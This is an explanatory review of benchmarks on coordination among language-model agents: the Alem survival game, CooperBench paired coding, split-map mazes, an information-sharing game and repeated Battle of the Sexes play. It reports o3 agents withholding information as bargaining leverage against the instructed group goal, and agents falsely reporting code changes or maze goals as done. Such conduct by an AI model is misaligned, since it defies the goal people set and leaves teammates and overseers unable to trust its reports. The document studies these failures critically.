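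### A survival world with adjustable difficulty

Real work involves many such moments, and agents must first notice each one. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a survival game called Alem. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore nine levels, where they gather materials, make tools, trade and fight. Some targets require a handover, in which one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. Others require two or all three agents to act on them in the same step. The game draws new requirements for every episode, so agents cannot rely on a memorized pattern.

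The parameter α sets how hard it is to coordinate, and is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. An agent that attempts another agent's speciality succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on Easy but only 10% on Hard. A higher α also shortens the time for handovers and makes more targets require the whole team. The map and the places where agents can cooperate stay the same.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, with three copies of one model in each team. They report the percentage of the maximum reward that a team earned, with separate scores for the base game and for achievements that need coordination. These are some of the results on Hard:

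| Team | Base game | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The human team played one two-hour session and got through only 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so its score probably understates what people can do. But the players knew the game far better than an ordinary team would.

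The separate scores help distinguish poor coordination from weak individual play. GPT-5.4 earned twice as much of the base reward as Gemma 4 26B but less than half as much of the coordination reward, so weak play in general cannot explain its lower coordination score. Tessera and colleagues also compared Alem with a single-agent baseline and found that having to coordinate lowers performance.

The models' average of about 6% is much weaker evidence of a coordination problem, because they did slightly worse on the base game than on coordination. Their average was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard, while the trained agents' total fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Tessera and colleagues infer that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter. But most models never got past the basic achievements, so weak individual play probably explains much of the low average.

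Removing messages had a more specific effect, mainly lowering coordination scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their base scores changed much less: Gemini's fell by about 2 points and Gemma's rose by 1. Gemini's messages assigned an action to a teammate more often than Gemma's did (41% of messages against 31%), and more often arranged when to act (36% against 22%).

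The models also differed in how they used a private scratchpad. Gemini often wrote down a plan, sometimes with an entry for each coming turn, such as giving wood to a teammate on turn 11. Gemma mostly noted its position and status, which it would see again on the next turn anyway. Without the scratchpad, Gemini's coordination score fell to 13.1%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Both models scored lower on coordination and on the base game with less reasoning, so reasoning seems to help play in general.

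Tessera and colleagues also tried six teams that mixed different models. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of their members' single-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, although five did better on the base game. Clashing habits are one possible reason for the lower coordination scores. Roles also mattered, as one mixed team's coordination score rose from 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior to 8.6% after the three models swapped roles.

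Long prompts probably did not cause the low scores, because the software writes a new prompt at each step with only the last eight observations and actions. Invalid commands were probably not the main problem either, since many teams survived for a long time while earning little. But Alem is not strictly a common-payoff task. The team's score counts an achievement no matter who unlocks it, while the game by default rewards agents individually and gives coordination bonuses only to those who take part. Some targets also offer a safe payoff to an agent that acts alone.

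### Two programmers who cannot see each other's code

Programmers who work on separate copies of the same code have to rely much more on what they tell each other than agents in Alem, which can usually see whether a teammate has turned up. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks of this kind, made from 12 open-source projects. Two agents start with the same code, and each has to add a different feature. Each sees only its own feature's description, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features.

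The researchers proved that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each set. In 77% of the tasks, however, their own separate solutions conflict when merged. The features are also small, each taking on average about 52 changed lines in one or two files.

In the solo baseline, one agent had to add both features. The table shows each model's success rate, calculated from the published counts for solo agents and for pairs that could talk.

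| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30% in their summary and a loss of around half for the leading models. The loss is 41% in an analysis that weights each difficulty level equally. In raw counts across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, or 46% fewer.

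Some of that drop has causes other than poor coordination. The solo agent reads both descriptions, works in one copy of the code and has nothing to merge, while an agent in a pair has to learn about the other feature from its partner. Giving both agents both descriptions would show how much of the drop comes from missing information and how much from failing to work together. Task length is a less likely cause, since each agent in a pair has less to write, and allowing more than 100 actions did not help.

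The agents succeed or fail together in the scoring, but the instructions make this less clear. Each agent's instructions are to implement its own feature and avoid conflicts when the two versions merge. An agent that finishes its own feature but breaks its partner's may therefore treat its task as successful.

In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the growing difficulty of coordination. But if each agent adds its own feature, more features also have to pass. If each feature independently passed 83% of the time, two would both pass in about 69% of runs, three in 57% and four in 47%. The actual results with three and four agents were worse than this, so the extra features probably explain only part of the fall.

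### What the messages changed

Agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on communication, yet pairs that could talk did no better than pairs that could not. With an ordinary merge alone, messages raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5 pairs passed the tests from 14% to 20%. But when that merge failed, the software tried keeping both agents' lines, which brought the share to about 27% with or without messages. So the messages mainly prevented overlaps that the software could often repair anyway.

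Agents were better at agreeing on which lines to edit than on how the code should behave. In one task, two agents had to add two options to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other reversed the order. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly said that capitalization should not matter by default. The second later reported the opposite default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

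Pairs that shared a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs. Early planners may also have been better at coordinating in other ways, but when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the difference appeared in seven of the eight groups. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. Messages like these earned points directly in Alem, where agents had to meet and act together, but in CooperBench a pair could avoid every conflict and still fail the tests.

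### Missing information, broken promises and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each by hand to one of three causes: wrong expectations about the partner (42%), broken commitments (32%) and poor communication (26%). With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 29% to 56% for wrong expectations and 16% to 40% for poor communication, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

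When communication fails, an agent lacks information that its partner could have given. In one run, an agent described a choice between two approaches and asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" It never got an answer, and both agents continued on assumptions that might have been incompatible. The record would look the same if the partner had deliberately withheld its answer.

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, to run before anything else in the function. It later reported the work as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on that promise and could not verify it because the agents worked on separate copies of the code. The agent may have forgotten the change, lost it in a later edit or wrongly believed that it had made it.

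The most common cause was that an agent heard its partner's plan but did not act on it. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where it would insert its code. A then wrote its own part as if B's code would not exist, and the merge failed. In another run, A warned B that they would have a conflict if B also added A's part. B added it anyway, with an error, and the merged code kept the wrong version. Models showed a similar gap in Ackerman's game and EnactToM, where they could often say what a partner knew but did not use it when they acted.

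The boundaries between these causes are not sharp. For example, the contradiction about capital letters could count as poor communication or as a wrong expectation. In a related analysis of symptoms, Khatua and colleagues attributed a failure to coordination only if they had evidence from the agents' conversation. They treated all other failures as coding errors. GPT-5 applied these rules to all the failed runs, and human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases.

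These percentages describe failed runs, not the gap between pairs and solo agents. A single GPT-5 agent failed 52% of the tasks, so many of the failed GPT-5 pairs were probably working on tasks that one agent would also have failed.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to wrong expectations, though they did not test this. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check, but an agent in a separate copy of the code has to trust its partner's reports. In some successful runs, agents made reports easier to trust by confirming a division of work to each other, giving exact line ranges, or offering their partner a choice between two complete plans.

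### One maze and two half maps

A shared maze gives a cleaner test of whether agents can combine what they know. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models mazes on a six-by-six grid, with a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average. Each model tried the mazes in three ways:

- alone, with the full map;
- alone, with two maps that each hid about half of the squares but together showed everything;
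- with a copy of itself, where each copy had one of the two incomplete maps.

The pairs could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns, but both agents had to agree before each move. They travelled along one route, so they succeeded or failed together. Success is therefore more clearly shared than in Alem or CooperBench.

The main score gives credit for partial progress. If *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left at the end, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75, and a pair that ends up farther away than it started gets a negative score.

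About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps alone, and almost all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The table shows results for some of these pairs.

| Pair of copies | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
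| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The models also worked alone with the two incomplete maps, so trouble combining the maps does not fully explain why pairs did worse. But the solo task was easier in other ways. A single agent proposed a whole route and could then review it, while a pair had to track its position through a long conversation and agree on every move, with no review. Testing a single agent that had to move one step at a time would show how much of the loss comes from tracking position and how much from working with a partner.

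Davidson and colleagues think that limits on context and turns are unlikely to explain the gap. They identify some problems with scoring. GPT-4.1 extracted the route from each conversation, and the few failures of GPT-5 pairs came from this step, not from GPT-5's moves. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid but the grading software could not handle. Cohere's Command models sometimes announced that they had reached the goal when they had not. These problems make some scores too low, but they do not readily explain a drop in nearly all the models.

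### The first message

Many pairs had trouble because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one wrote the row first and the other read the column first, so the square that one called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other. The agents did not immediately notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in both systems. Conventions clash in Cat and Dog too, but here a single sentence could have resolved the clash.

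The stronger o3 usually prevented this with its first message. It explained how it would number the squares, gave the starting position, and asked for the missing parts of the map. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but did not propose a coordinate system. Together, the two models averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's style and plan only a few moves ahead.

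Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of the opening by letting o3 begin the conversation and then replacing it with a weaker model. A single message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weak models. At that point o3 had seen only half of the map, so it could not have revealed the full route. Bringing in o3 later helped less, especially after the weak models had talked for several turns.

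Across 53 pairings, pairs that did more to establish a common description of the maze scored higher (correlation 0.69). Stronger models may be better at both. Davidson and colleagues adjusted for the models' strength, but they assigned the models to groups themselves and used other models to label the conversations. The experiment with o3's first message is better evidence because it changes how the conversation starts while a weak model does the rest.

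### What newer models do

Working in pairs barely reduced GPT-5's performance in the six-by-six maze, and its pairs also did well in mazes up to ten by ten. In CooperBench, however, GPT-5 completed 42% fewer tasks as a pair than alone. An agent that can share a map and agree on a route may therefore still fail to fit its code to a partner's. *The Collaboration Gap* suggests that the losses might be larger in more realistic work. The GPT-5 results fit that prediction, but the two baselines differ too much for a direct comparison.

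In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), another building task with incomplete views, several agents have to construct one three-dimensional structure whose final form none of them fully knows. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to better coordination, and better messages from individual agents did not guarantee success.

No one seems to have published a repeat of CooperBench with models from the second half of 2026 yet. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) returns to the maze and again includes a solo agent with the full map. Its instructions are clearer than those of Davidson and colleagues, telling the agents that they will make each move together and that their two maps contain enough information, so they do not need to explore. This should prevent agents from splitting up as the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did.

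The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a maze task with human partners. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B. The model and the person each controlled a figure, and the team had to reach a common target in as few turns as possible. Models that had reliably solved mazes alone in an initial test almost always acted for themselves when the person had no advantage. When the person had the shorter route, these models involved the person in roughly 80% of their first decisions. Command R, which was much weaker alone, made no such distinction. The stronger models could thus divide the work sensibly when one route was shorter, but the study did not test whether they can coordinate with another model or keep a promise over a long task.

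## Telling inability to coordinate from unwillingness to cooperate

Researchers commonly interpret a low score in a purely cooperative game as a lack of ability, which assumes that the agents were pursuing the shared payoff. An agent may be able to do its part but pursue another goal, such as earning more than its teammates. For example, a coding agent may break a promise to another because an edit was lost or because it put its own feature first.

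Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut designed the task in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* to separate inability, which they call a failure of competence, from unwillingness, which they call a failure of cooperation. Unwillingness here means that the agent knew how to help and could have done so, but did not. The term describes behaviour and need not imply that a language model wants things as a person does.

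### Ten agents who can share for free

Ten copies of one model play employees of an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent with all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then receives a new one.

On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. A public directory lists who has what. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, so it loses nothing by sharing. It can also send a false value, in which case the recipient loses half the revenue for the task and the sender loses nothing.

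Suppose Ann has two of the four pieces she needs, and the directory shows that Ben has the other two. She asks him for both, he sends them on his next turn, and she submits the task on hers. Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that always plays this way. It asks every holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds from request to submission, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, which is the ceiling for the models' scores. It slightly exceeded 200 because agents gradually collect pieces that they can use again.

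### A common payoff only in the instructions

The prompt tells every agent to maximize the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. The software, however, records revenue separately for each agent. If R₁ is the first agent's revenue, R₂ the second's and so on, the agents' instructions are to maximize

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

When Ben sends Ann a piece, he helps her finish a task, which raises W but leaves his own revenue unchanged. An agent that pursued only its own revenue would have no reason to send the piece or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between W and an agent's own revenue the instruction–utility gap.

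In a strictly common-payoff task, every agent would receive W, so there would be no gap. The results therefore cannot refute the usual inference for such tasks. They show what can happen when only an instruction makes the payoff common. CooperBench has the opposite arrangement, since its scoring is shared but each agent's instructions are mainly about its own feature.

A language model learns about either payoff only by reading, and this prompt gives it two possible goals. Just below the instruction, a "Revenue Board" lists each agent's earnings and marks the model's own line with "(YOU)", much like a contest scoreboard.

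### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues had each model play two further versions of the task. In the first, the software asks the listed holders every round for each piece an agent lacks, and the agents decide only whether to reply and when to submit. In the second, the software answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide only what to ask for and when to submit. The researchers interpret a low score in the first version as a failure of cooperation and a low score in the second as a failure of competence.

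The experiment covered eight models from 2025, with five games per version. The table shows how many tasks five of these models completed, as a share of the ceiling.

| Model | Software sends the requests | Baseline | Software sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 50.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6% | 38.6% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
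| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 78.9% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both came close to the ceiling when the software sent the requests, so it is fairly clear that they were willing to share. Most of their baseline loss came from asking for too little or too late.

The three OpenAI models show the opposite pattern. They all scored above 90% when the software replied, so they can ask for information and submit tasks, but they all scored below 20% when the software sent the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models actively withheld information even though they understood the goal.

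Eight models are too few to show whether general capability helps, hurts or makes no difference to cooperation, although the paper's title also suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The o3 model completed far fewer tasks than the weaker o3-mini, but across all eight models the correlation between capability and completed tasks was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8.

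### More requests and fewer finished tasks

Withholding alone does not explain o3-mini's scores. At baseline, o3-mini sent 94.6 truthful replies per 100 requests, and its task count was half the ceiling. Agents that refused to share would already have done badly at baseline. Automating the requests should not make a team of such agents do worse, because it only gives each agent more chances to help. But o3-mini's output fell by two thirds when requests were automated.

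The appendix gives two measures that help explain the fall. The first counts truthful replies per 100 requests, and can exceed 100 because it includes information that nobody asked for. The second is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted.

| Model | Replies, baseline | Replies, automated requests | Ready tasks submitted, baseline | Ready tasks submitted, automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
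| o3 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 76.5 | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 65.0 | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7 | 93.8 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1 | 95.9 | 99.8% | 96.2% |

When the software sent the requests, GPT-5-mini replied to a larger share of them but completed half as many tasks as before, so greater reluctance to reply can't explain its lower score. Both GPT-5-mini and o3-mini also became worse at submitting tasks that were ready. Submitting a task raises both the agent's own revenue and the group's, so neither a selfish nor a cooperative agent has a reason to wait.

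The same problem affected o3 at baseline, where it submitted only 44.6% of its ready tasks. It submitted all of them when the software handled the replies. So o3 could submit tasks but often failed to when it also had to deal with other agents' requests.

These measures have problems. An agent can have only two tasks waiting, but o3's figure implies more leftover tasks than ten agents can hold. The measure probably counts a waiting task again each round, in which case it shows delay rather than tasks that agents never submitted. Another table gives o3-mini a baseline reply rate of 70.5% for what seem to be the same games, which would still be high for a model that refuses to share.

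One possible explanation is message overload. The software repeats its requests every round until the missing pieces arrive, so a team that is slow to reply has to read more and more messages, which may slow it down further. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3 for o3-mini. Much of that increase comes from o3-mini completing fewer tasks, but the averages still imply that messages per game rose from about 450 to about 820. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly six times as many tasks with only about 630 messages per game.

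With 20 agents, o3-mini completed 187 tasks, or 46.8% of the nominal maximum of 400, which is only slightly below its 51.4% with ten agents. Yadav and colleagues report a much larger fall in the share of ready tasks submitted, from 95.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with 20, and they attribute such falls to the difficulty of handling more partners. But the 46.8% is a share of the nominal maximum, not of ready tasks, so it can't be compared with the 95.4%.

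The reply rates for 20 agents can't show whether overload is the cause either, because they don't look like separate measurements. Each is 85% of the rate for ten agents, even for the perfect-play program, which answers every request by design. Overload remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it properly.

### What the agents wrote about sharing

Each agent had to explain its strategy in a field called "private thoughts", which the other agents could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for certain words and phrases. They counted an entry as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage or bargaining, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They did not count entries about waiting for a reply, since waiting can be innocent.

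By this count, 39.3% of o3's thoughts contained hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 0.1% for o3-mini, and none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A Gemini agent planned to answer two teammates' requests first to build goodwill.

This is good evidence that o3 often bargained, but not that o3-mini did, although Yadav and colleagues write that the thoughts confirm deliberate strategic choices in the models their decomposition had identified. The o3-mini thoughts also come from games that averaged 27.2 completed tasks, compared with 102.8 at baseline, so at least some of them must come from games outside the baseline set. For o3, the two averages match.

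The figure for o3 has weaknesses too. The search counted any entry with the word "leverage" as defection, so it would include a harmless plan to "leverage agent 2's data". Agents also reread their earlier thoughts on every turn, so one decision to bargain could reappear in many entries. And as the paper acknowledges, a model's explanation may justify an action without having caused it.

One of o3's thoughts suggests a misunderstanding: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders keep a copy of what they send, but o3 may have believed that it would lose the information. The prompt printed in the appendix doesn't mention this, and it uses the word "transfer" to describe what the send command does.

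A careful agent could work out the rule by checking its own list of information after sending a piece. In the printed example of a mid-game prompt, pieces the agent has sent remain on its list, but pieces it has received are missing. The example may only be an illustration. If real prompts looked like this, agents could not have relied on their lists to learn the rule or to see which tasks were ready.

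If o3 did believe that sending a piece meant losing it, keeping one it needed was not necessarily selfish, since only one of the two agents could then use it. But o3 also held back pieces it did not need so that it could trade them later, and even given that belief, this looks like a failure to pursue the group's revenue. o3 completed 80 tasks in games of 30 rounds, compared with 34.4 in games of 20, so the bargaining seems to have delayed sharing more than it prevented it.

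Yadav and colleagues find the trading language surprising because, they write, the task had no market mechanics or financial framing. But the prompt describes a company with revenue in dollars and pieces of information named after budgets, sales and markets. This wording could easily lead a model to bargain. However, all eight models were given similar prompts and most of them seldom bargained, so the wording is at most part of the explanation.

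### A protocol, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the task:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others had requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The payoffs stayed the same.
- A bonus gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- Limited visibility removed the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' memory of their own private thoughts.

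The table gives the average number of completed tasks, with the change from baseline in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+82.6%) | 100.0 (+190.7%) | 42.0 (+22.1%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25.3%) | 123.0 (+19.6%) | 133.0 (+29.4%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99.3%) | 137.3 (+74.5%) | 117.1 (+48.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+5.9%) | 125.8 (−4.7%) | 112.2 (−15.0%) |
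| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2.4%) | 162.8 (+1.1%) | 161.8 (+0.5%) |

GPT-5-mini doubled its output with the protocol, a short list of steps that did not make sharing more profitable. It improved less with the bonus, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two results do not overlap. If GPT-5-mini had fully understood the task and held back only because sharing earned it nothing, the protocol should not have helped so much. The model seems to have at least partly misunderstood what the goal required. The paper describes this model inconsistently, as limited by cooperation in the decomposition and by competence in the discussion of the protocol.

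However, one of the protocol's three steps is an order to send information, so a reluctant agent that obeys direct orders would also improve. GPT-5-mini's reply rate rose by similar amounts with the protocol (from 45.4 to 62.0) and with the bonus (to 59.5), so the protocol affected sharing as well as the other steps. Testing a protocol that covered only requesting and submitting would show how much of the gain came from better execution.

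By contrast, o3's output nearly tripled with the bonus, a much larger gain than with the protocol, and again the confidence intervals do not overlap. One would expect this from an agent that gives weight to its own revenue. This result and o3's reasoning about bargaining make it the best candidate for unwillingness among the eight models.

A confused but cooperative agent might also respond to the bonus, though. The bonus signals that sharing is desirable, and it would compensate an agent that wrongly believed it was giving a piece away. If the agents counted the bonus as part of the system's revenue, sharing would also directly increase the total they were supposed to maximize. Even with the bonus, which gave a purely selfish agent a reason to answer every request, o3 reached only 49% of the ceiling, so selfishness can't explain all of its difficulty.

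Limited visibility was meant to reduce competition between agents, and it helped o3-mini slightly more than the other two changes did. But it also shortened the prompt and prevented agents from rereading their earlier plans, so the gain may have had nothing to do with competition. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse with limited visibility, but this may be due to chance, because its results varied widely between games.

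### When the partners want different things

Payoffs can also contain a conflict of their own. In the Battle of the Sexes, a classic game in economics, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and other models play ten rounds of it with these payoffs, A's first:

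| | B chooses football | B chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In some games, both players do better by choosing the same option than by choosing different ones, but each prefers a different option. If they keep choosing different options, an observer can't tell whether they failed to coordinate or whether each was holding out for its favourite. People who play such a game repeatedly often coordinate by taking turns between the two favourites.

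Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, so it matched the program in five rounds and earned 50 points. If it had followed the program's pattern from the start, it would have earned 85 points, with 10 points in each of five rounds and 7 in each of the other five.

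Self-interest alone can't explain why GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, since doing so lost it 35 points. Holding out can raise a player's score if the partner eventually gives in, but the program GPT-4 was playing with never did. A preference for a particular label can't explain it either, because when the researchers gradually changed the payoffs so that the other option gave GPT-4 more points, it switched to choosing that one every time.

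To find out whether GPT-4 had missed the program's alternating pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move. It predicted correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it read the same game as an outside observer, but it did not use these predictions when choosing its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's move before choosing, it began to alternate in the fifth round. Matching the program's move in every round from then on gives 71 points.

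The payoffs were the same with and without the prediction step, so GPT-4 did not need an extra reward to give way. It had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it until the prompt included that step. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, since the ordinary prompt required an immediate choice.

The prediction step also helped GPT-4 coordinate with people. In a test with 195 participants, some played with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, those who played with the predicting version matched its choice more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a better prediction does not remove the temptation to defect, participants' scores hardly differed between the two versions.

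Van Duijn and colleagues, because of their textbook, describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, like the one Riemer and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors. They conclude more generally that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". However, GPT-4 did not cooperate readily in Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where it never cooperated again after a partner had defected once. When told in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

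GPT-4 is several generations old, and the other models in these experiments also date from 2023 or earlier. The results show how to tell a failure to predict from a failure to act on a prediction, but they are weak evidence of how current models would play.

### Tests that narrow down the cause

Researchers have several ways to investigate why a team failed. Each changes one part of the task or examines a different kind of evidence.

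| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Let software take over one side | Whether the loss remains in the part that the agent still controls | Whether the change also made the agent's work easier or harder |
| Give every agent the same payoff | Whether separate payoffs had caused the loss | Whether the agent understands or pursues the new payoff |
| Spell out the policy | Whether the agent can carry out steps that it did not work out for itself | Whether it had misunderstood the goal or was reluctant until it received a direct order |
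| Swap partners | Whether the loss depends on who the partner is | Whether the cause is skill, conventions or how the partners treated each other |
| Read the reasoning | What the agent states about the rules, its partner and its plan | Whether the stated reasons produced the action |

Software can take over one of the agent's reasoning steps as well as replace a partner, as when the Hanabi engine supplies the deductions from past hints. Either way, the test works best if the rest of the agent's job stays the same. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents request, reply and submit, but no version automates submission alone or with only one of the other two steps. If software sent the requests and submitted ready tasks, the agents would only have to reply, and a low score would be much better evidence of withholding. Limiting repeated requests would also reduce the risk of overload.

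Researchers can also place one language model among nine copies of the perfect-play program. In the original experiment, all ten agents run on the same model, so an agent may hold back because its teammates do. If the agent shares freely with partners that always help, it is probably willing to cooperate but expects something in return.

Yadav and colleagues hid the board, but this left the separate payoffs in place. They did not test equal payoffs, which they could have done by crediting every agent with the group's total revenue and showing only that total on the board. If o3 had then continued to bargain, it could not have been doing so to raise its own revenue, provided that it understood the new rule. If it had stopped, its earlier bargaining would have come either from a different goal created by the separate payoffs or from a misunderstanding of the task caused by the old board.

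The effect of swapping partners is harder to interpret in games where players' preferences conflict. *CoopEval*, which compares ways of sustaining cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, reports that cooperation based on repeated play declines sharply when an agent's partners vary. A regular partner can reward or punish a player in later rounds, so players have less reason to cooperate when their partners change. Cooperation can therefore drop with new partners even if the players understand each other.

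Reading an agent's reasoning is most useful for finding false beliefs, such as o3's apparent belief that it would lose what it sent. If an agent states the rules correctly and then plans to withhold something its teammate needs, that is better evidence of unwillingness than a count of words like "leverage". The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the agent is willing to cooperate, because an agent may not mention everything that affects its choice.

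Researchers could combine several of these tests for o3. The prompt could state that senders keep a copy of each piece and that every agent receives the group's total revenue, and the software could submit all ready tasks. Before each turn, researchers could ask o3 to predict how sending a piece would change the total, much as GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move. If o3 correctly predicted that sharing would raise the total but still withheld pieces that others had requested, inability would no longer be a good explanation for its behavior.
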